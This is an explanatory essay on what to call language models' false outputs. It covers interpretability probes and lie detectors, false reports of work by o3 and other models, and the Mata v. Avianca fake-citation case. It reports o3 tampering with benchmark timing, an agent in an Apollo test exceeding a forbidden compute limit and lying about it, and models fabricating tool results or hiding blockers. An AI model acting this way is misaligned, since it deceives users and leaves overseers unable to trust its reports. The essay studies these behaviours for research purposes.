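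The autoencoders were trained on the base model's activations, yet the features they found also controlled refusals in the finished chatbot. Pretraining never rewards a model for declining to answer, but it had apparently taught the model to distinguish names it has facts about from names it doesn't. Google's developers then included examples of refusals in post-training, and Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this training repurposed the existing distinction. This supports doubts that a model trained on text merely copies the text's surface.

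The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The additions to the activations were about twice the size of the activations, so the experiments show the feature's effects when it is greatly exaggerated. When the researchers asked the chatbot whether it was sure it knew a given name, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones. Turning up the features shifted that answer only slightly, so the chatbot's answers about its own knowledge were a poor guide to the signal inside it.

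The researchers also studied questions that the chatbot did answer, looking for features whose activity before the answer began differed between right and wrong answers. The best one in a small Gemma chatbot had an AUROC of 73.2%, which means it would correctly rank a randomly chosen wrong answer against a randomly chosen right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation." So a feature connected with human reports of missing information also gave some warning of the chatbot's own errors.

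### Reading truth and uncertainty from the network

Researchers were looking for such warnings before these experiments. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know". *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a single linear layer that uses the network's activations after the last token to predict whether the model's answer is right. This kind of predictor is called a probe. Researchers train it by adjusting the weight it gives each activation, using questions for which they know whether the model answered correctly. A later version uses the activations immediately after the question, before the model answers.

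Other researchers looked in models' activations for signs of whether a statement is true. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) describes three such studies. Azaria and Mitchell predicted from activations whether a model's output was likely to be false, Burns and colleagues recovered a signal of truth without labelled examples, and Li and colleagues used such signals to change what a model wrote. In *Truth is Universal*, two dimensions of the activations were enough to separate simple true statements from false ones in models from three families, including Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B.

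These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that nothing inside a language model corresponds to how things are. They are weaker evidence that the model has one general signal of truth, because probes often fail on material unlike what they were trained on. A probe trained on questions about cities, for example, may have learned something specific to cities. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports this problem in detectors that use a model's internal representations.

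Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, tested different probes under matched conditions. Probes that read the raw activations were hard to beat when the test questions resembled the training questions, but probes that read a compressed or more structured version held up better when the questions changed. The wording of the prompt and how researchers labelled answers as right or wrong also made a significant difference. A high score on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence that a probe would work in a deployed chatbot.

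*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* repeated the search for features that separate known from unknown names in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model than the Gemma ones and trained to reason before answering. The best single feature separated the two kinds of name with an AUROC of 0.814, and an ordinary probe reached 0.887. As in Gemma, the signal was strongest in the middle of the network. But turning that feature up or down had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge. The evidence that a single feature controls refusals comes mainly from the smaller Gemma models.

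*Ghost Tracks* follows features from layer to layer inside a model and offers preliminary evidence that one candidate usually dominates when the output is factual. During hallucinations, several candidates become active and compete, and none clearly dominates. This is almost the reverse of the predictive account of human hallucination, in which one expectation dominates too easily. If the finding holds up, these errors look more like unresolved uncertainty followed by a forced choice, which supports calling them "guesses".

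### Do deception features become active when a model makes things up?

If a model contains a sign that its answer is doubtful and answers anyway, one might call the answer a lie. In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Scott Alexander writes that when researchers observe an AI while it hallucinates, they see features related to deception activate, so that it "fails an AI lie detector test". He had planned to call the post "Lies, Not Hallucinations".

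The claim is probably based on an earlier post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. *The Road To Honest AI* asks whether AIs that make up legal cases are hallucinating like a psychotic person or deliberately lying, and concludes that they are lying, because "the internal pattern representing honesty goes down". The pattern comes from *Representation Engineering* (2023), by a large team that included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety.

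To find it, the team gave a model pairs of tasks that differed only in whether it was told to act honestly. In a simplified example from the blog post, one task is to name the capital of France truthfully and the other is to lie about it. The team used the differences in activations within many such pairs to calculate a direction, which they treated as honesty. They could then track how strongly it was present while the model wrote, or add it to the activations to make the model more honest.

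The two halves of a pair can differ in more than honesty. In the honest half, the model outputs the fact it recalls, such as "Paris", while in the dishonest half it outputs something else. A direction that separates these halves might track lying, but it might also track whether the output comes from a recalled fact. A made-up court case doesn't come from a recalled fact either, so the supposed honesty signal could fall even if the model had no true answer to hide.

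One of the team's examples is open to this kind of doubt. The detector gave a slight signal of dishonesty when a model truthfully reported its grade, a D-. The team noted that the model had given the letter D a probability of 39.8% and the letter C 37.3%, and took this as a sign that it might have lied. But a model that was uncertain which letter to give would produce the same probabilities.

*Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?* builds a detector for Mistral-7B, an open chatbot, by much the same method and tests it on requests for lies, unanswerable questions designed to provoke hallucinations, and other common kinds of request. The detector had trouble telling an actual lie from text about lying. It tended to respond to negations, and in arithmetic problems it could respond when an unlikely word replaced "dollar". It also responded in cases where the model was not making anything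 up. The paper suggests that the detector is better understood as detecting when a model is not retrieving facts.

This interpretation fits the work on known names, where a model's internal state also differs between inventing an answer and recalling one. The evidence suggests that the state often differs when a model makes something up, but it does not show that the difference is an intention to deceive.

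Features labelled "deception" do not reliably indicate deception, even when a model lies deliberately. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which lying helped them win. The models lied, but the features that software had automatically labelled "deception" were rarely active when they did.

Any lie detector is also hard to check. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) argues that most earlier work conflates hallucination with intentional deception. A detector trained on examples that mix the two can't show that they are the same.

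Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran into both difficulties in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They asked models the same questions neutrally and then under pressure, and treated contradictory answers as possible lies. When a stronger model reviewed these cases with full information about the correct answers, about 25% of the labels changed. They cite this as evidence of how hard it is to tell deception from confusion. They then trained models to judge whether their own answers had been lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. The trained detectors seem to have learned the surface form of each situation.

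Detectors that read activations haven't established a general signature of lying either. *Did You Lie?* reports tests on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they appeared to believe. Every detector that relied on activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. The post concludes that existing detectors can't support high-confidence claims that a model is lying.

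Friends persuaded Alexander to give up the word "lies" too, and his reason is a good one. A liar normally has a different answer in mind, but the AI has no better answer than "John Smith" to hold back. The word "lie" fits the Karpathy error even less well, because the network responded as if it had the answer.

### When an internal signal counts as a belief

Even a perfect probe would leave open the philosophical question of whether the model itself can tell what is true. People can read a drought from a tree's rings, but the tree doesn't use its rings to detect droughts. Similarly, a researcher may read the truth of a statement from a model's activations even though nothing in the model depends on that information.

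In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief.

1. Accuracy: the representation should usually mark true statements as true and false ones as false, at least on subjects where the model has plenty of information.
2. Coherence: its verdicts should fit together. If it gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a probability of 0.9, it should give the denial about 0.1.
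3. Uniformity: it should work in the same way across subjects, from cities to chemistry.
4. Use: the model's behaviour should depend on it.

None of these conditions is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures in a network to be approximately coherent. For example, a representation of what most people think could be coherent and still include the myth about the deadly penny. Uniformity helps rule out a probe that has learned a peculiarity of one subject, which causes many of the failures on new material. Uniformity comes in degrees, and they expect real models to fall somewhere in the middle. They also acknowledge that on many philosophical accounts a belief needs no internal representation, so a model that fails these conditions might still have beliefs in some other sense.

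In experiments, the hardest condition to meet has been that the model use the information it has. *Abstention Geometry* describes a probe that used activations from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a question was answerable. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on answerable and unanswerable questions, was 97.4%. The model itself declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

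Suppose a user asks 1,000 questions, 100 of them unanswerable, and the probe is equally accurate on both kinds. A program that followed the probe would decline about 97 of the unanswerable questions and wrongly decline about 23 of the other 900. The model would decline about 24 of the unanswerable ones. The model contains the information needed to avoid most of these errors, but its answers mostly don't reflect it.

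*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found the same gap for the answers themselves, and it describes the information the model needed as "present but not used". In one test, the model had to pick the correct value from about 50 candidates and often chose a wrong one. A probe could still recover the correct value from the network's last layer in 73.9% of those failures, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

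Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal representation by altering it and checking whether the output changes. The Anthropic study did this with features that come closer to representing the world than the features for names do. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt never mentioned it, and the model suggested visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, which is common in disorders of the bile ducts and gallbladder. Its answer therefore depended on features that stood for a condition that would explain the symptoms. This is a single case, but it is direct evidence against the claim that a model's words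 connect to no internal representation of what they are about.

The features for known names also meet the condition of use, at least partly, since changing them changed whether chatbots answered. They have some uniformity, since they work across people, films, cities and songs. But their content is narrow. They indicate whether a name is familiar enough to have facts attached, not whether Batkin plays pickleball or Karpathy wrote a certain paper. This makes them more like a fallible gauge of how much information the model has than beliefs about the world.

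### A malfunction without a misperception

In a chatbot that has learned to decline when it lacks the facts, the Karpathy answer is a malfunction by any ordinary standard. It departs from that behaviour, and the researchers could prevent it by correcting the faulty signal. This is a problem for critics of the word "hallucination", who say that a false answer is the system doing what it always does.

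Critics can keep premise 3 for base models. "Pickleball" was a successful continuation, and although base models already have features for unknown names, no part of a base model has the function of turning those features into refusals. Critics can also reply that the faulty signal was about the model's own information, whereas premise 3 is about misrepresenting the world. Critics who reply this way keep the premise as worded, but they concede that some false answers are failures of a particular part and not just the normal result of imitation.

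Calling several kinds of failure "hallucination" hides differences that affect how developers could fix them. If a chatbot has a clear internal signal that a question is unanswerable but rarely abstains, the connection between the signal and its answers is weak, and developers could strengthen it. In the Karpathy case, the signal itself was wrong, so they would need one that responds to the missing fact instead of the familiar name. A chatbot that repeats a popular myth may have neither fault.

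Even the Karpathy case bears only a limited resemblance to human hallucination. His name was in the question, and the network processed it correctly. The mistake was to treat a familiar name as a sign that the requested fact was available. It is like taking a stranger for an old classmate and confidently greeting him by the wrong name. We would say that someone who did this had misrecognised the stranger, not hallucinated, because there was a person there.

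## Work reported but never done: false statements after training by reward

Claude 3.5 Haiku was wrong about who had written a paper, which is a fact about the world. Language models also make false statements about their own work, such as claiming to have run a program, searched the web or finished a task. No book or website could have recorded whether the model ran a program a minute ago, so these errors don't come from missing facts in the training text. These errors bear on premise 2, that developers train a language model to continue text as people would, because many come from models that developers also trained heavily with rewards.

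### What a reward checks

Pretraining makes a model more likely to produce text that people wrote. In training with checkable rewards, the model writes the text itself. It might attempt a maths problem sixteen times while a program compares each final answer with the known solution. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failed ones.

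The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), a developer's report on the models' tests and risks, describes two models trained by reward to write a long chain of thought, or written reasoning, before replying. In this training, an attempt can succeed without resembling anything a person has written, and a wrong answer fails even if most people would give it. Premise 2 is therefore a poor description of such a model's training as a whole.

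But the check covers only part of each reply. These are typical cases.

| Task | What the program checks | What it usually leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | The final answer | A claim to have double-checked it |
| Programming | Whether the code passes the tests | A claim to have run the tests |
| Research question | Whether the answer matches a reference | A claim to have read certain pages |

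Suppose a model replies to a programming task with code and the sentence "I ran the tests and they all passed", although it ran nothing. Training makes the whole reply, including the false sentence, more likely if the code passes and less likely if it fails. If the sentence is equally common in good and bad attempts, training doesn't make it more likely overall. It does become more likely if a person or another model also grades the reply and favors replies that sound thorough.

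Developers often maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. Suppose the reply can either falsely claim that the model ran the tests or admit that it didn't. The best probability p for the false claim then satisfies

p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × e^(d/β)

p₀ is the probability of the false claim before this training, d is the average extra reward for making that claim, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the result when p₀ is 10% and β is 0.05.

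| Extra reward for the false claim (d) | Probability after training (p) |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | 1.5% |
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 23% |
| 0.10 | 45% |
| 0.20 | 86% |

When the claim doesn't affect the reward, it stays as common as imitation made it. A small advantage in reward can make an occasional phrase frequent, and a small disadvantage can nearly eliminate it. Imitation still matters because it supplies p₀, and training can't reward a sentence the model never produces. But the sentence's final probability no longer has to match how often people write it. Without the penalty, any advantage would push that probability towards 100%, whereas the model that best imitated the Australian corpus gave "Sydney" exactly the 70% it had there.

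Rewards can also go wrong through reward hacking, in which a model passes the check without doing the task. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, asked o3 to make a computation run faster on a graphics chip. According to OpenAI's system card, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded a very short time. Across all the tasks it gave o3, METR detected attempts of this kind in about 1% of runs. These were tests, not training, but they show how a model can pursue the score instead of what the score is meant to measure.

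### A prime number and a laptop

The best-known study of false accounts of a model's own work is *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, tested a pre-release version of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and has since withdrawn. The version they tested had no tool for running code, so any claim to have run code was false.

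The researchers first found the behaviour by talking to the model themselves. They then had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, play the user and look for more cases, and used software to search those conversations for patterns. They tested other OpenAI models the same way.

In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random 512-bit prime number, which is about 154 digits long. o3 gave a number and described the Python program that had supposedly generated and tested it. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. When the user asked for the real prime, o3 said that it had closed the program and the number was lost. In another conversation, o3 insisted that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer.

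The first false statement in each conversation could have been a slip, but o3 invented more details to support it when asked follow-up questions. A model that guesses a birthday at random contradicts itself when asked again, whereas o3's inventions were consistent with each other because each reply continued a conversation in which its earlier claim had already been stated as fact.

### Why o3 described code it never ran

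Chowdhury and colleagues offered several explanations but did not claim to have established any. Some apply to chatbots in general. Pretraining leaves models prone to inventing things, and training on ratings can reward agreement with a user who assumes that the model has run code. A model trained with a code tool may also keep acting as if it had the tool when it no longer does.

The transcripts fit the idea that the phrases came from human text. Programmers who post a result and explain how they got it have usually run the code. Those who haven't run it mostly don't post, just as people who haven't seen a film mostly don't review it. A model that imitates such posts learns to describe running code the way people do, including running it on a laptop.

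Chowdhury and colleagues found OpenAI's "o" models more prone to these claims than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two further explanations concern the "o" models in particular. Rewarding correct final answers may encourage them to guess. It may also encourage them to work through what a program would do as if they were running it, which can help on some problems and mislead the user on others.

The other concerns what the model can see. OpenAI's software removed the chain of thought from earlier turns before o3 wrote its next reply. When a user asked how it had found the prime, o3 could see the number but not the reasoning that had produced it. The honest answer would have been that it didn't know. If training seldom rewarded such answers, o3 would be more likely to describe a method that somebody could have used.

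Commentators disagreed about how much rewards were to blame for this. One noted that o3 claimed to have spent a weekend reading documents that it had processed in 36 seconds. He thought the claim was too obviously false to deceive anyone and gained o3 nothing, but would be natural from a person given the same task. He concluded that o3 was improvising, as base models do, rather than lying. Another replied that a model would behave in just this way if it had learned to exploit language models that graded it, because a claim that wouldn't fool the user might still have raised its score during training.

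Both explanations can be right under the formula above. Imitation explains why a model would mention a weekend at all, and a grader's preference could explain why it often does. We would need to know how OpenAI graded o3's replies during training to tell how much each contributed.

OpenAI's own tests of o3 measured a different kind of error, using PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly available facts about people. The figures below are percentages of all questions, and the last column is the remainder.

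| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |

o3 knew more than o1, the older model, and also gave about twice as many wrong answers. For every 100 questions, it attempted 29 more than o1 did, which brought 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer cost a point, o1 would win by 31 to 26. OpenAI noted that o3 tends to make more claims overall and that understanding the cause would take more research. On SimpleQA the two models were closer, with o3 right on 49% of questions and wrong on 51%, against 47% and 44% for o1.

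These results are consistent with a model having learned to answer whenever it can. They don't show that the same habit led o3 to make up a laptop, since neither test included questions about a model's own actions.

### What newer models leave out

Current models still give misleading accounts of their work, though the failures OpenAI now emphasises are less striking. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable public model, and the more efficient GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

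OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this problem called "Blocker Deception". The company had already separated such failures from factual errors in an October report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). That report has a section called "Hallucinations", then a later one on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, followed by "Blocker Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". So OpenAI still uses "hallucination" for false answers but prefers "deception" for misleading reports of work.

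Most definitions of hallucination also fit omissions poorly. Suppose an agent has to update the prices in five files, cannot find the fifth, and reports "I updated the prices in the four regional files." The report is true, but a user who asked for five files may still conclude that the job is finished. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* could cover this case because it includes false claims that an output only implies, though the agent invented nothing.

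How well a model reports its own actions can now affect whether a company releases it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company considered not quite safe enough. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI's Saachi Jain explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within what the user had authorised and the other on reporting the actions it had taken.

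The tests may understate the problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that developers are losing ground when scores stay similar from one model to the next, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested. If a model reports its work more carefully when it detects a test, its score is a weaker guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI similarly warns of the earlier model, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

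Anthropic's models have had similar problems, though the evidence is weaker. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent web page, collects users' complaints about Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users say the model reported that a command had succeeded or a test had passed when the tool had never run or the software had cancelled it. In one complaint, part of a batch of commands had been cancelled or seemed to return nothing, and the model made up both the missing output and an instruction from the user. We can't tell from these complaints how often this happens.

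### Changing what earns the reward

If rewards cause misleading reports, changing the rewards should change the reports. OpenAI tried this with GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. During training, it gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, such as ones that depended on a broken tool, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI reported signs of deception in 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses on a sample of typical conversations, compared with 4.8% of o3's. When researchers asked questions about pictures but removed the pictures, o3 gave confident answers about 87% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

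GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new rewards. It does show that false reports are not a fixed result of learning from human text.

A training mistake provides more direct evidence. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a test called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", based on behaviour that OpenAI researchers had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. They had traced a form of this behaviour to a bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool in training. The model learned to use the tool for arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. It did not learn this from human writers, because people have no reason to do arithmetic in a search tool to appear diligent.

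*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a different approach. After the model replies, researchers ask it for a "confession" that lists any instructions it broke and any shortcuts it took. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original reply. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

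Confessions show that a model can often describe its conduct accurately when accuracy earns the reward, but they don't stop it from giving a misleading report in the first place.

### Copied phrase, rewarded guess or misreport?

A false report of work, such as "I ran the tests", could be a phrase copied from human writing, a guess that tends to earn reward, or a misreport, meaning that the model had information about what happened and wrote something that conflicts with it. The wording alone doesn't show which it is.

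Researchers could begin by giving the same prompts to versions of a model saved before and after its training with rewards. If false claims of completed work are just as common in the earlier version, imitation is the likelier source. If they are much more common in the later version, researchers could repeat the training with a grader that checks the record of what the model did. If false claims then became less common, that would show that the original reward had encouraged them. Transluce's comparison of OpenAI's models suggests that rewards are the source, but it can't isolate their effect because the models also differed in their data, design and access to earlier reasoning.

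The chain of thought is another source of evidence. OpenAI uses "verbalized metagaming" to mean reasoning in which a model considers how someone will grade or reward it. If a model wrote that a grader would probably prefer a report of passing tests, and then reported that its tests had passed, that would be strong evidence for a rewarded guess. The absence of such reasoning would be weaker evidence, because a habit strengthened by training may not appear in the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will regard highly. That judgement is based on experience with the finished model rather than a measurement of its training.

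To identify a misreport, researchers need to know what information the model had. When an agent fails to open a file, it receives an error message, which stays in its input unless the software removes it. If the agent then reports that it read the file, the report contradicts a source the agent had, which is a faithfulness error, like a summary that names the wrong candidate. If the agent later admits that it never read the file, this supports the same conclusion, because it shows that the model could still use the information.

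*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) applies a similar idea to statements about the world. Like Hopkins and colleagues' study of lie detectors, it compares a model's neutral answers with those it gives under pressure. It measures accuracy by whether the neutral answers are correct, and honesty by whether the model contradicts them under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models lied substantially when pressed.

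In one test described in OpenAI's o3 system card, an agent came close to telling an ordinary lie. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave the agent 100 computing credits, too few for an urgent job, and told it not to change the limit. The agent raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator later asked about the unusual usage, the agent said it had stayed within the original limit and gave a false explanation for its success. It had information about the change, and its false account hid the fact that it had broken a rule. Apollo had strongly nudged the models to pursue a goal, so the test shows that they could do this under pressure but not how often they would do it unprompted.

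On this evidence, o3's claim about a MacBook looks mainly like copied phrasing that training had failed to discourage and may have encouraged. Training rewarded GPT-5.1 Thinking for pretending to search. An agent that doesn't mention that a file was missing is misreporting if the error message was in its input, even if the agent has nothing resembling an intention to deceive.

"Hallucination" suits none of these well, but it fits two other errors better. o3 described a picture that wasn't there, and users found Claude Opus 4.8 reporting output from cancelled commands. In both cases, the model wrote as if it had received an input that never arrived. The case of Beth Barnes's missing blog post was similar. Leaving aside the question of experience, these errors match Slade and Bentall's definition of human hallucination more closely than a wrong birthday does, because a question about a birthday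 doesn't refer to any input beyond itself.

### A system that asks why people wrote what they wrote

Rewards can push a model towards truth only where someone checks the answer. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose "Scientist AI", a system that would aim at truth throughout. It would explain and predict events but not pursue goals in the world. Their main concern is safety, because they fear that systems trained to imitate or please people could develop goals of their own and deceive us.

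The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then uses those theories to answer questions. In simplified notation,

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

The sum is over the theories. If two theories fit the data equally well but disagree about the answer, the system should report a probability near 50% instead of confidently picking one.

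A base model learns from "The capital of Australia is Sydney" that this sequence of words is likely. A Scientist AI would instead record that somebody wrote the sentence and consider possible explanations, such as that it is true or that the writer was mistaken, joking or lying.

For example, suppose the data consist of seven holiday-forum posts that name Sydney and one atlas that names Canberra. A model that imitated these eight statements would write "Sydney" 87.5% of the time. Now suppose a theory holds that forum writers often name the most famous city whatever the truth is. They write "Sydney" 95% of the time if it is the capital and 80% of the time if Canberra is. The atlas is right 99% of the time. If the two cities start out equally likely and the sources are independent, the odds for Canberra are

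(0.99/0.01) × (0.80/0.95)⁷ ≈ 30 to 1

That is a probability of about 97%, although most of the text names Sydney.

The result depends heavily on the theory. If the forum writers were instead independent witnesses who were each right 80% of the time, each post would multiply the odds of Sydney over Canberra by four, and seven posts would multiply them by 16,384. That would outweigh the atlas, and the system would give Sydney a probability of 99.4%. Treating text as evidence therefore helps only if the system also works out how reliable the writers are and whether they copied one another.

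Calculating these probabilities exactly is impossible for realistic data because there are too many possible theories. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate them. One candidate method is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce explanations in proportion to their probability instead of searching only for the best one. More computing power should bring the approximation closer to the correct probabilities.

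Researchers have built parts of this. In *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), Hu, Jain and colleagues, including Bengio, used a GFlowNet method to train a language model to sample intermediate reasoning steps that would explain an answer. On tasks such as multi-step arithmetic, the model could learn from fewer examples than ordinary methods need. The paper tested one technique on narrow problems, whereas the 2025 proposal is a research plan for a general system. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop that system, and it plans to start from existing open models. An early use would be as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

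One difficulty is making sure that the system's internal variable for "this statement is true" stands for truth. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the general problem. A network trained on answers that people have checked could learn to report what is true or what people would conclude is true. Both give the same answers wherever the checkers were right, so the training data may not distinguish them. A Scientist AI that learned to report what people would conclude would still be imitating people, in a more elaborate way.

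If the design worked, some familiar errors should disappear. When asked for a stranger's birthday, the system would give each date a probability of about 1/365 and report that it had no useful evidence. It would treat a post about running code on a MacBook as evidence that somebody owned one, not as an example of how to describe its own work.

A system built to represent the world would still make mistakes, but they could no longer be excused as successful imitation, which is the argument against calling them "hallucinations". The word still wouldn't fit all of them. If every atlas in its data contained the same misprint, the system could reason perfectly and be wrong, as a historian can be when relying on a forged letter. If it wrongly treated the forum writers as independent sources, the mistake would come from a bad theory. "Hallucination" would fit better if the system's own theories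 and data supported Canberra as Australia's capital and its network still reported near-certainty that it was Sydney. That is close to how the predictive account explains human hallucinations.

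## Invented court cases and the proposal to say "bullshit"

A chatbot's false statement does more harm when someone passes it on as fact. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a court document citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, and it answered yes, much as o3 later stood by its claim about a made-up laptop.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater cite the incident in "ChatGPT is bullshit", a 2024 paper in *Ethics and Information Technology*. They also wrote the Scientific American article with the Macbeth example. They argue that when ChatGPT makes things up, it is bullshitting in Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than hallucinating or lying.

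### What the lawyers asked and what the court held

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the court filing because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court.

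In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel sets out the prompts. The first told ChatGPT to "argue that" bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it gave a general answer that cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for cases, with prompts such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT made them up. Like Armstrong's request for a review of a film that doesn't exist, these requests presupposed that there was something to find.

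The invented cases imitated the form of real ones well but their content poorly. "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" had a docket number, a correctly formatted citation and the names of three real federal judges. But the docket number belonged to another case, and the person suing changed partway through from Susan Varghese, whose claim concerned a death, to Anish Varghese, who couldn't board an overbooked flight. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented case, "Petersen v. Iran Air", cited itself as a precedent.

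In March 2023 Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases. In April the court ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and he filed excerpts that came from ChatGPT. By then Schwartz had also looked for the Varghese case and failed to find it.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and whether the other cases were fake. It replied that Varghese "does indeed exist" and that the decisions were in legal databases such as Westlaw. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of this exchange. In May he presented the replies as assurances that had misled him. In June he said he had asked only after the court threatened penalties, when he already suspected the answer. He said the reply confirmed that ChatGPT was responding "without regard for the truth of the answers it was providing". This description is very close to Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, though Schwartz had an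 obvious interest in blaming the program.

Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he held that lawyers have a duty to check what they file. He found that both men had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had read none of the cases he cited, and Schwartz had good reason to suspect that cases were fake but avoided confirming it. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on them and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of a fake opinion. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

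Such filings have since become common. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus some in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) estimates 712 decisions as of late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 the database listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI. Nadia Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) reports that most involve people representing themselves. The figures cover only invented material that a court noticed and wrote about, so they don't show what share of filings contain it.

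### Frankfurt's definition

Frankfurt first published his essay "On Bullshit" in 1986. He argues that a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter pays no attention to it. One example is a student who hasn't done the reading and wants to sound knowledgeable. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a crowd that the people make their town wonderful. The politician doesn't know or care whether this is true, and he doesn't mind whether they believe it, as long as they think he is sincere.

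Bullshit in this sense can be true, since the people may in fact make the town wonderful. The word could therefore apply to a chatbot's correct answers as well as its false ones.

Frankfurt is less clear about whether bullshit has to involve deception. He usually describes it as a lack of concern with truth, but in one passage he writes that the bullshitter necessarily misrepresents what he is up to. Hicks, Humphries and Slater point out that some of his examples don't fit that passage. In one, Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She was hardly trying to deceive him into thinking she knew how such a dog feels.

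They therefore divide bullshit into two kinds:

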